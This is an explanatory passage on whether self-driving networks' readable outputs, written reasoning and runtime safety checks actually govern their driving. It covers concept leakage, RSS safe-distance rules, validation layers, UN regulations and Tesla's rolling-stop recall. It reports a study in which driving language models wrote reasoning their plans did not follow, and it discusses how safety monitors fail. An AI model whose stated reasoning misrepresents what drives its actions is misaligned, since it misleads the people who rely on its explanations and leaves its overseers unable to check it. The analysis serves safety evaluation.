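A bottleneck can still change what a network relies on. In another experiment, the team pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and reassigned the backgrounds before the test. The network without concepts misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. A wing colour occurs in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor predictor of it. But the bottleneck models did far worse than on ordinary photographs,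 and Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on which concepts people choose.

### What else a concept can carry

It may seem odd that replacing a prediction with the truth can make an answer worse. Suppose a car should brake more for a pedestrian, and also more on a wet road, but the designers gave it only one concept, "pedestrian ahead". Joint training could produce the following code:

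| Scene | Reported probability of a pedestrian | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian, dry road | 0.1 | None |
| No pedestrian, wet road | 0.3 | Gentle |
| Pedestrian, dry road | 0.7 | Gentle |
| Pedestrian, wet road | 0.9 | Hard |

If engineers count any probability above one half as a detection, the concept is right in all four scenes. But "correcting" 0.7 to 1 makes the car brake hard on a dry road, and correcting 0.3 to 0 stops it from slowing on a wet one, because the number also contains information about the road that isn't part of its label.

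Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a definition of the kind that affects the answer. A concept leaks when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's version of it, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the reported probability exactly determines the right amount of braking, while knowing only whether a pedestrian is there leaves two possible amounts.

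Joint training encourages leakage because anything that improves the answer also lowers the loss. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) credit that finding to Margeloiu and colleagues, and show in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that separate training doesn't prevent leakage either. They trained a network to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using only images of other digits. They then froze it and trained a second network to decide from the first network's two probabilities whether a digit was odd or even. Since the true concepts were always "not a four" and "not a five", the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

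The first network had never received any information about odd and even numbers. But its probability for "four" depends on how much an image resembles a four, which differs systematically between, for example, nines and zeros. The second network could use those differences. Keeping the final error away from perception therefore removes the training pressure to encode hidden information in the interface, but a planner can still learn to use any information the interface contains.

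Missing concepts make this worse. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task where the answer is yes if at least two of three independent concepts are true, and gave a jointly trained model labels for only two of them. They scored models by how often a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case. A model using only the two labelled concepts can score at most 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its two concept outputs must also have carried information about the third. Adding an unlabelled output for the missing concept didn't reliably separate it from the others.

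In these experiments, one concept's output also carried information about other concepts, so that concept appeared to matter more to the answer than it did. Even a careful reader would get the model's priorities wrong by inferring them from the weights in its second half.

### Attempts to stop the leak

One remedy is to round each concept's probability to yes or no before passing it to the next part. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on two artificial datasets whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. Models that used probabilities were highly accurate, which was only possible through leakage, and rounding reduced their accuracy to around 50%.

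Rounding outputs to yes or no doesn't stop all leakage, since ten such outputs can still distinguish 1,024 kinds of scene. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than one might expect. Rounding also removes information a planner needs. A 51% chance of a pedestrian and a 99% chance both become "yes", which is the loss of uncertainty that Elluswamy complained about in modular systems. Keeping the probabilities would let a planner be cautious, but other information leaks through them.

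Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using the leak to find problems with the concepts. If a model does much better with probabilities than with rounded concepts, people have probably left out something relevant or defined a concept badly. In the braking example, rounding would hurt performance because the interface has no entry for wet roads. Engineers could add one if they recognised what was missing.

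Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to define leakage more precisely and to measure it. This is hard because leakage doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its output for "young", which helps it classify a person as male. The paper proposes a score that compares how well the learned concepts predict the answer with how well the true concepts do, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) treats leakage as a form of shortcut learning and proposes a measure based on information theory.

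*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the usual concept loss. A good representation of a concept should be sufficient, containing everything about the concept, and minimal, containing nothing else, but this loss rewards only sufficiency. On this account, rounding is an improvised way to make outputs more minimal, and a more principled remedy is to penalise extra information during training. Designers would still have to choose the penalty's strength, and a strong penalty could remove information that the car needs but nobody labelled.

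A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the answer than the true ones did, using one training run for each of four designs. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two variants scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts didn't explain its answers. Anyone who uses a leakage score to approve a design also needs to check that the answer depends on the concepts.

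### When a module doesn't do its named job

The same problem can affect whole modules. A neural module network answers a question by assembling a small program from learned modules with names such as "find" and "relocate". People can read the program and see what each module produced. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the program explains the answer only if each module does the job its name suggests. Previous work had examined these outputs only informally, so the paper introduced module-wise faithfulness, a measure that compares each module's output with what a person would expect.

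Suppose a system must answer whether a dog is next to a sofa, and training rewards only the right answer. The "find dog" module could mark both the dog and the sofa, and a later module could separate them. The program would still read "find dog, find sofa, compare positions", even though the first step no longer picks out only the dog.

An engineer can check each module's output against labelled examples, as Waymo's engineers can check whether the sensor module found the objects in a scene. This shows whether an output is accurate, but not whether the next part of the system uses it. Driving research now includes several cases where the next part didn't use an accurate output.

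### Maps that the planner never receives

Weng and colleagues built the PARA-Drive network after analyzing UniAD's modules. It plans from a shared grid of features, and its map, tracked vehicles and occupied squares are only auxiliary outputs. With the modules that produce these outputs switched off, it ran 2.77 times as fast as UniAD.

PARA-Drive's intermediate outputs were about as good as UniAD's. With the same image network, PARA-Drive scored 0.33 on lane mapping and 0.35 on tracking, compared with UniAD's 0.30 and 0.36. But erasing a lane boundary from PARA-Drive's map would not change its planned path, so outputs of similar accuracy can play quite different roles in two systems' decisions.

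Weng and colleagues claim that their design gains speed without compromising interpretability. They suggest running the extra modules only when people need them, such as for a display or a safety check. Their claim is reasonable if interpretability means seeing what information the shared grid contains. If the map shows a cyclist, the planner had access to information about the cyclist, but the map doesn't show whether the planner used it. A driver watching the display would probably assume that it did. Running the modules less often also makes the display lag behind the road, though this is a smaller problem.

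In UniAD and Waymo's system, learned vectors bypass the readable outputs, which therefore fall somewhere between a bottleneck and an auxiliary output. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* treats such bypasses as a direct route for unlabelled information, and notes that removing them can greatly reduce accuracy. Weng and colleagues found the same in driving when they gave the planner only a readable output. In a system with a bypass, an object list may well influence the plan, but measuring how much requires editing the list and checking how the plan changes.

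### Reasoning that the plan doesn't follow

Some driving networks, such as Waymo's EMMA, can write an explanation in ordinary language before they plan. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that the plan follows from this text because the network can read it when planning.

The researchers built a dataset of about 50,000 driving scenes from nuPlan. For each scene, they gave GPT-4.1 the images, the true positions of nearby objects and the path the human driver then took, and asked it to explain that path. Each explanation describes the scene, analyses causes and ends in a decision. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 of the explanations and sent back only two. The researchers then trained vision-language models to produce both the explanation and the path. They withheld different inputs from different versions of the models and tested each version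 on 2,800 scenarios.

The table gives results over three seconds for the main model, which has seven billion parameters. "Motion and route" means a text description of the car's current motion, its recent path and where it should go.

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route; writes reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| Images, motion and route; no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.6% |
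| Motion and route only; no reasoning | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Images only; writes reasoning | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.6% |

The reasoning and the images each made almost no difference. The version that wrote reasoning collided in about 11 fewer of the 2,800 scenarios, a difference that could easily be chance.

In a more direct test, Song and colleagues let the first version write its reasoning, replaced the decision in it with an incompatible one from another scene, and had the model generate the plan from there. Its closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. If the plans had followed the replaced decisions, many of the cars would have made serious errors.

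The researchers also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path in the text input, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre reversed as well. In every sample they inspected by hand, the reasoning still correctly supported the original direction, for example a left turn when the car planned to turn right.

The loss helps to explain why. Training scores each word of the reasoning and each coordinate of the path on how well the model predicts it from everything that came before. If the car's recent motion predicts the path as well as the reasoning does, nothing in the loss favours the reasoning. When Song and colleagues trained the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate positions and speeds and the right format, the closed-loop score fell slightly to 91.7. A format reward can ensure that the output includes reasoning, but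 it doesn't require the plan to depend on it. Leaving reasoning unscored, as OpenAI does, doesn't make the answer depend on it either.

Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan. The evidence is strong for these models on this test, but it doesn't show that written reasoning never affects the plan. A model without images could score 92.5, so few situations in the test required a car to understand its surroundings to do well. The main comparison also lacks a version that plans from images alone without writing reasoning, which would show whether reasoning helps when the model can't simply continue its recent motion. And the replacement test changed only the final decision, so the plan may still have depended on the written description of the scene.

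Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They added a false sideways speed, equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed, to the text. The end of the planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. For GPT-4o, which they hadn't trained on driving, it moved by 2.6 metres. The overreaction is clearly a fault, but some response is appropriate because any planner should take its own speed into account and still images reveal little about it.

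The team also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a network draws on each earlier piece of text or image. In the final layer, as one of the models generated the path, 27% of its attention went to the motion and route, 19% to its own reasoning and 2% to the images. The replacement test is more informative than these figures because it measures whether the plan changes. The attention figures alone would suggest that the reasoning matters quite a lot.

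### A concept display on a real car

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tried to give drivers explanations that do affect the car's plan. The team, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, published the work in *Nature* in 2026 (Motional, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*). Their method, CW-Net, adds a layer of named concepts to a trained planner. The layer turns the planner's internal features into probabilities for those concepts, which feed into the car's decision instead of being a separate output. A display then shows the driver a concept such as "approaching pedestrians".

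They tested it on a real car with a human behind the wheel and ran a study with 120 participants. They report that the explanations improved people's grasp of what the car would do and when it might fail. Eoin Kenny told MIT News that such real-time information "lets you test the system during deployment". If a car keeps stopping for no visible reason and the display always shows the same concept, the driver can guess which situations will make the car stop again.

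Details in the 2024 preprint show how difficult it is to base an explanation on what actually caused the car's behavior. In one reported event, the label "close" was an auxiliary output from a parallel classifier that had no influence on the planner. Backup rules, not the planner, stopped the car for a cyclist, so even a faithful explanation of the planner couldn't account for that stop.

The network also often got the concepts wrong. Their average F1 score was 0.31, compared with 0.92 in the bird experiment. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a concept's real occurrences that the network finds with the share of its detections that are right. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.31 means that each is 31%.

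An inaccurate concept can still be a good explanation. If the network falsely detects a stopped vehicle and brakes because of it, "stopped vehicle" is the explanation the driver needs to see. But low accuracy also makes it harder to know what a concept represents. An output that often disagrees with its label may respond to something else that is useful for planning. The preprint reports no test for such leakage, so it doesn't rule this out.

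An explanation can help people predict a system's behaviour without being a cause of it, just as a weather app helps people predict rain. A classifier that runs in parallel with a car's driving system could help the driver in this way, as long as its output correlates with the car's behaviour. The risk is that this correlation fails in an unusual situation, when the driver needs the display most.

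The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the project's page described CW-Net in September 2026 as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and the developers warn that a commercial display must not distract drivers.

### What Tesla would need to show

Tesla responds to the charge that a single network is a black box by saying, correctly, that such a network can also produce readable outputs. PARA-Drive shows that these outputs can be as accurate as those of a more modular design. Tesla would still need to show that the driving depends on them.

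Engineers could start with 100 scenes in which the car brakes for a pedestrian. Suppose they remove the pedestrian from the camera images, and the car now brakes in only ten. The pedestrian was therefore the reason for about 90 of the stops. They then restore the images, remove the pedestrian only from the readable output, and find that the car still brakes in 85 scenes. The share of the effect that passes through the output is

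(100 − 85) / (100 − 10) = 15/90

or about a sixth. In a true bottleneck the share should be close to one, and for an auxiliary output it is zero. The engineers should also remove something irrelevant, such as a pedestrian walking away on the far pavement, to check that the plan doesn't change whenever someone edits the output.

This test works only if the planner receives the output being edited. If Tesla's readable outputs are auxiliary, editing them doesn't change the plan. Engineers would have to change the internal features that produce both the output and the plan, which is harder. Koh and colleagues note that even when a combination of internal values predicts a concept well, nobody may know how to alter those values so that only that concept changes. Tesla could instead feed the outputs back into the planner, but this would create a designed interface of the kind it gave up.

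Edits can also mislead. If engineers delete a pedestrian from the object list while the images still show one, the network receives a combination that never occurred in training and may respond erratically. Engineers can reduce this problem by including some edited examples in training, but they would then be testing a slightly different network.

A system can pass this test without showing what it pursues. If a car brakes because its intermediate output contains a pedestrian, the reason may be that training penalised collisions or that the recorded drivers slowed down near people. To tell which, engineers would need scenes where these would lead to different behaviour, such as a pedestrian behind a solid barrier.

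If the plan depends on an output, they could also measure the system's trade-offs. In Elluswamy's puddle scene, they could raise the reported depth of the water until the car moves into the oncoming lane, then repeat this with longer detours. The depth at which the car switches, for each length of detour, would show how it weighs the puddle against time in the oncoming lane. The estimate would need many edited scenes, and it would be meaningful only if the depth output carried information about depth and nothing else.

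## Do limits placed outside the learned part hold?

Engineers may be unable to tell why a network chose a particular plan, even when its outputs are readable. They can still restrict which plans the car carries out by putting a check between the planner and the controls. A working check protects people from a dangerous plan whatever its cause, including a badly chosen objective. But the check needs information about what is on the road, and somebody has to write its rules.

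### Penalties and hard limits

As the stop-line example showed, designers can put a rule into the planner's cost function as a penalty or impose it as a hard limit. With a penalty, the planner breaks the rule whenever doing so lowers the other terms by more than the penalty adds. Suppose a car loses 1,000 points for going a metre over a stop line, but a mistake in another term gives it 1,500 points for the same metre. The car will overrun the line. With a hard limit, the same mistake can't cause an overrun, because the planner discards any trajectory that crosses the line before it compares costs. A hard limit therefore holds even if the rest of the objective is wrong, provided the limit itself is correct.

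Designers don't always use the words this way. In *Rapid and Safe Trajectory Planning over Diverse Scenes through Diffusion Composition* (2025), a "safety filter" adds a large penalty to any trajectory that turns faster than the vehicle can, and then picks the cheapest. This works like a hard limit as long as one candidate respects the bound. If every candidate breaks it and pays the same penalty, the penalty cancels out. (The planner can also try again a fixed number of times, after which the vehicle stops.)

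Learning to score plans better doesn't create a limit either. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) describes a network that judges candidate plans by their longer-term risks. On the NAVSIM benchmark, it scored 99.5 for avoiding collisions, compared with 98.9 for an earlier planner that generated its candidates in the same way. Its progress score was slightly lower, at 88.7 instead of 89.1. That is probably a good trade, but in another scene the network could accept more collision risk to make more progress.

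### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted a standard that any self-driving car could meet, however it plans. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper on RSS, calls it a "safety seal" for the car's decisions. All three worked at Mobileye, which would benefit if regulators adopted its standard.

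RSS's designers considered it hopeless to prove safety by counting miles. To show that a car causes at most one death per billion hours, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. They also accepted that no car can avoid every crash, since a car surrounded by others can do nothing if one swerves into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and that it can make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

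The model turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where it can't see well, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the paper gives a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

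If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at B or less. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it brakes.

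Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 m

If the gap falls below 43 metres, the rear car has half a second to respond. It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. This provably prevents collisions, because the gap has to become unsafe before the rear car can hit the one in front, and the formula ensures that a car which responds properly from that moment will stop or regain a safe gap in time. The same reasoning applies every time the gap becomes unsafe.

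Others have checked this work. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that the rule for following distance prevents collisions within the model. Someone at the supplier Mobis Parts Europe found a small error in the original derivation and published it on LinkedIn, and Braun corrected it in *Minimum safe distance* (2018). Nobody could correct a following distance this way if a network had only learned it from training data.

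### Choosing the numbers

The proof assumes that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B, and that the rear car can brake at least as hard as b and has measured the gap and the speeds correctly. People have to decide how cautious to be about each assumption, and the choice makes a large difference. The last column below assumes that every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

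| Assumptions at 20 m/s | Minimum gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 43 m | 1,500 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m | 1,350 |
| Rear car brakes by at least 6 m/s² | 24 m | 2,490 |
| Response takes 1 second | 63 m | 1,060 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68 m | 980 |

Suppose regulators assume that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s², but the car in front brakes at 10. In the worst case, a car following at 43 metres hits it at about 23 km/h. Regulators could prevent that crash by assuming 10 instead, but the lane would then carry about 9% fewer cars, and physics doesn't determine which assumption is better.

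Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that regulation should set the numbers, because those numbers define what a driver may assume about others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving "social", since it depends on what a particular society accepts. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the distances as intentionally conservative. RSS therefore still relies on the value judgements that Tesla finds difficult to codify, but it puts some of them into a few numbers that people can dispute.

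Those numbers can affect ordinary driving as well as emergencies. If the planner's objective rewards progress and doesn't separately penalise following closely, the planner may score higher by keeping the car at the minimum allowed gap. The 43 metres would then become the car's usual gap in traffic.

### Waymo's validation layer

In August 2026, Waymo said that its validation layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this part of its design non-negotiable.

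The layer is partly learned. Waymo says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". This makes sense if the layer has to judge collision risk. A program can compare a plan's braking with a fixed maximum, but to tell whether the plan endangers a cyclist, it has to predict what she will do. So even when the limit is a written rule, a network can be what decides whether a plan breaks it.

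Waymo also calls the validation layer independent, but it isn't clear how independent the information it uses is. In December 2025, Waymo said that the module that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the validation layer relies on those signals, it could share some of that module's mistakes.

Suppose a planner proposes 100 dangerous trajectories, 60 because perception missed an object and 40 because it planned badly around objects it knew about. A check that uses the same list of objects might catch 39 of the 40 but none of the 60, which leaves 61. Better rules could catch at most one more. Adding a second perception system that finds 90% of the missed objects would let the check catch 54 of the 60, leaving seven.

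In its account, Waymo doesn't say how often the layer rejects a trajectory or what the car does next. Knowing both would help outsiders judge whether the layer handles rare mistakes or routinely corrects the planner.

### Checking a single network

Engineers can add the same kind of check to a monolithic network if it outputs a plan they can read. Waymo's EMMA, for example, outputs its trajectory as a list of coordinates, which a program can test without knowing how the network produced them. If the network outputs only the next steering and acceleration commands, as Tesla's does according to Elluswamy, the program has to calculate where those commands would take the car.

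*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) shows that a guard can limit trained end-to-end driving models without retraining them. Its five rules, based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and a simple model of how a car corners, each set a bound on throttle, braking or steering. The guard replaces any unsafe command with the closest safe one. The researchers report that task success rose by 15%, so the guard did more than make the car stop.

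Some limits can be checked without information about the car's surroundings. Sideways acceleration in a bend is v²/r, so checking it requires only the car's speed, v, and the radius of the turn, r. At 15 m/s, any turn with a radius under about 56 metres exceeds a limit of 4 m/s². But checking a following distance requires an estimate of the next car's position and speed, so a guard that enforces one works only with networks that expose this information.

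Auxiliary outputs are more useful for checking a plan than for explaining one, because a check only needs the list of objects to be accurate, whether or not the planner uses it. But the list and the plan may come from the same internal features, so both may leave out the same cyclist. To avoid this, engineers need a second perception system that reports objects and speeds in a fixed format. This would bring back the kind of interface that the single network was supposed to replace, although only the check would use it.

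### How the checks performed

Many run-time checks follow a pattern called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its parts as a capable controller that does not need to be trusted, a safe controller that may perform less well, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use.

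Researchers outside the large robotaxi companies have tested several such checks since 2025. They mostly tested checks they had built themselves, so the results aren't fully independent, and none of them shows how well Waymo's layer works.

*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports the clearest success. It adds a filter to a partly trained driving policy, and the filter changes the policy's actions when they would bring the vehicle too close to the edge of the road. In four simulated traffic scenarios, the policy averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions without the filter and none with it. This is good evidence that a filter can make up for a partly trained policy. But the tests covered only five 30-second runs of each scenario, or ten minutes in all, which is far too short to show how often the filter would fail in normal use.

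In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a filter supervised a learned cruise control for 90,000 time steps. In 1,224 of them, it could find no acceptable action and fell back on an emergency action. In 812 of those steps, even full braking couldn't satisfy every limit. In the other 412, the solver that searches for a safe action failed. Fallbacks made up only 1.4% of all steps, but they occurred in 140 of the 180 test runs.

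None of the fallback steps was a collision, but in 439 of the 812 steps where no action was acceptable, the car was already closer to the vehicle in front than the limit allowed. Another driver can make a limit on the gap impossible to meet. If someone cuts in 15 metres ahead, no action will restore a 43-metre gap at once. RSS avoids this by limiting how the car responds, since a car with working brakes can always start braking in time to comply. The car may still crash, but under the model the driver who cut in recklessly is then responsible.

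A system also needs a safe fallback for when a check rejects its plan. The system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) admits a trajectory only if it scores above a threshold. If no trajectory passes, the car brakes, but the braking doesn't have to pass the same test, so, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't carry the same assurance. Braking hard is usually a sensible last resort, but it may be one of the more dangerous options on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

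### When the estimate of the road is wrong

The car checks a hard limit against its estimate of the road. In the earlier example, suppose the car in front is travelling at 20 m/s but perception estimates 22 m/s. The formula then gives a minimum gap of 38 metres instead of 43. A car following at 40 metres passes the check, although that gap is unsafe.

In RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat good decisions separately from working hardware and software, and rely on at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. Their guarantee about planning therefore extends to driving only if those systems rarely fail together, an assumption that made Mobileye's 2016 argument hard to verify.

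Simulated tests can hide this weakness. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) added a monitor to a vision-language driving model. When the model's trajectory conflicted with the navigation command, a rule-based driver took over for at least a second. The simulator gave that driver a detailed map and the true positions of all other road users. On a real road, the rule-based driver would need its own sensors, and fog might affect them and the model's sensors at the same time.

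### Rules that a good driver would break

Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane, next to a solid line that the car is not allowed to cross. If the line is a hard limit, the car waits until the van leaves. If crossing the line only adds a penalty, the car crosses once the penalty for waiting is larger, but a mistake in another term in the objective could also make it cross.

Most designers would probably write an exception that lets the car cross into the other lane when the obstruction is parked and that lane is clear for far enough. The check must then distinguish a parked van from one waiting at a red light. A network is likely to make that judgement, based on brake lights, traffic ahead and whether anyone is in the driver's seat, so a learned part now decides when the hard limit applies. If the network mistakes a waiting van for a parked one, the exception applies and the car may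 pull out around a queue.

Designers could also rank the limits and let the car break a lower-ranked one to satisfy a higher-ranked one. They would then have to decide in advance, for example, whether staying in lane matters more than leaving extra room for a cyclist.

The rules in RSS have exceptions too. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that a car may benefit other road users by departing from the response that RSS prescribes. For instance, a driver might brake less than the rule requires because a motorcyclist is close behind, and would be at fault if judged only by compliance.

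### Cases without a rule

A check usually approves any plan that breaks none of its rules, even in situations its designers never thought of. For example, a car can keep a safe distance from everything, stay in its lane and obey the speed limit, but still drive past a burning vehicle.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* tries to show that few such cases remain by applying the model to 37 kinds of situation that came before about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes in an American database from 2004. This is a sensible test of the rules' coverage, but the crashes in that database happened to human drivers. A learned planner may get into kinds of trouble that the statistics don't include, for example by stopping in the middle of a clear road because of a shadow, which human drivers rarely do.

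Most existing checks also cover only immediate physical safety. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they test for collisions and road boundaries but not whether the car can still finish its trip after following a command. The car can therefore be safe at each step and still use up the range it needs to get home.

Designers could reverse the default and reject any plan unless the situation resembles one they have approved. This would catch more unforeseen cases, but the car would stop more often, sometimes in places where stopping is dangerous.

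Even written traffic law takes a lot of work to turn into limits. Mobileye states in *RSS Explained* that explicit rules are easy for a self-driving car, which will always stop at a stop sign, but a Chinese method for testing compliance, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*, uses 398 criteria. In the UN rules on driver assistance, which EUR-Lex publishes, regulators acknowledge that full compliance may not be achievable for some manoeuvres because traffic rules vary so much between countries. They rely on the driver's continued involvement to compensate, which isn't possible in a driverless car.

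### What the UN rules require

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted two documents that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Their content is similar, but they take effect in different ways.

UN Regulation No. 185, which covers the approval of vehicles under a 1958 agreement, was not yet in force in November 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends. The other document, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country has to incorporate such a regulation through its own process and may decide that it can't.

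According to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026), a system must comply with traffic rules, avoid collisions and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must demonstrate this in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the rules don't prescribe fixed test procedures. The rules rely more on safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

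The approach is technology-neutral, and none of these accounts mentions a requirement for a separate validation layer. A company with a single network could therefore seek approval with a convincing safety case, though a readable plan and an independent check might make that case easier to make.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an amendment that sets a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table about fallback, but the general standard is still the competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains a proposal that manufacturers should explain how they apply that standard, with no single method presumed better. Under this proposal, a manufacturer could choose the numbers in the safe-distance formula and defend them to the authority that reviews its safety case, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose them.

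Draft guidance also deals with limits that are too strict or need an exception. A system mustn't disrupt traffic unreasonably, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) clarifies that it may join a motorway even if others have to adjust their speed. The guidance also requires the system to be able to detect and respond to instructions from people such as police officers. The manufacturer may do this through remote intervention or by letting the officer drive the car. So when an officer waves a stopped car through a red light, a person can decide whether to break the rule.

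## Can a wrong objective be corrected?

A check after the planner can stop a bad plan, but the planner will keep producing it until someone corrects the goal behind it. Engineers have to discover that the goal is wrong, change it, and confirm that the change worked and didn't break something else. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, has records of several such attempts because companies have to report safety defects to it. The correction is called a recall even when it is only a software update.

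### A rolling stop that someone wrote

Before Tesla moved to end-to-end training, its driver-assistance software had a "rolling stop" function. It let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* lists the conditions. The driver had to have switched the function on, and the car had to be approaching the junction below that speed with a good view. The car also had to have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, and every road into it needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

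This specification is quite careful, and engineers could test each condition separately. But the behavior it allowed appeared to break state laws that require a complete stop. As far as the public record shows, the regulator objected to behavior that the software's developers had intended.

Claims Journal reported in 2022 that attention on social media led NHTSA to question Tesla about the function. They met on 10 and 19 January, and Tesla agreed to a recall on 20 January. An over-the-air update then disabled the function in 53,822 American cars. NHTSA pointed out that the law on defects covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe". Elon Musk replied that "there were no safety issues", and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function.

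The regulator and the company agreed on the correction about ten days after they started talking. Finding the problem took much longer, as the function had been in the software since a 2020 version. One reason for the delay may be that only a few thousand cars had the test software until late September 2021.

The change was also easy to check. Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, gave the software version to look for on the car's touchscreen. Seeing that version confirmed that the function was off, but the car could still fail to stop fully if it missed a sign or misjudged the stop line.

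Tesla later gave up its separate modules partly because it found human values hard to codify. In this case it had codified one clearly, which made it easy for the regulator to object.

### The same habit in the training data

A network that learns from human drivers can pick up rolling stops even though no one wrote a function that allows them. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz recount Musk's example that Tesla had to remove rolling stops from its training data so that its end-to-end system wouldn't copy them. They are competitors of Tesla and cite a Teslarati news article instead of a transcript, so Musk's exact words are uncertain. But the problem follows from how imitation works, so it doesn't depend on their account.

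Mobileye executives Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz use the example to answer a popular claim that end-to-end systems contain no "glue code", the hand-written code that joins the parts of a system. Supporters say that without glue code, careless engineers can't introduce bugs. The executives reply that engineers still write such code, but now it prepares the training data. They think bugs there may be harder to find, because programmers have established methods for finding bugs in system code.

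A small calculation suggests they have a point. Suppose a company has 1,000 clips of cars at stop signs, half from busy junctions and half from empty ones. At the busy junctions, 400 of the 500 drivers stop fully, mostly because they have to wait. At the empty ones, only 25 of the 500 do. An engineer writes a filter that deletes every clip in which the car's speed never reaches zero.

If the filter works perfectly, 425 clips remain, and only 25 of them (about 6%) show an empty junction, the situation that caused the trouble. With so few examples of it, the network could even learn that traffic is the reason to stop.

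Even if the filter misses only 2% of the rolling stops, perhaps because a noisy speed reading briefly touches zero, about 10 will remain at empty junctions alongside the 25 full stops. More than a quarter of the remaining examples at those junctions would then still train the system to make rolling stops.

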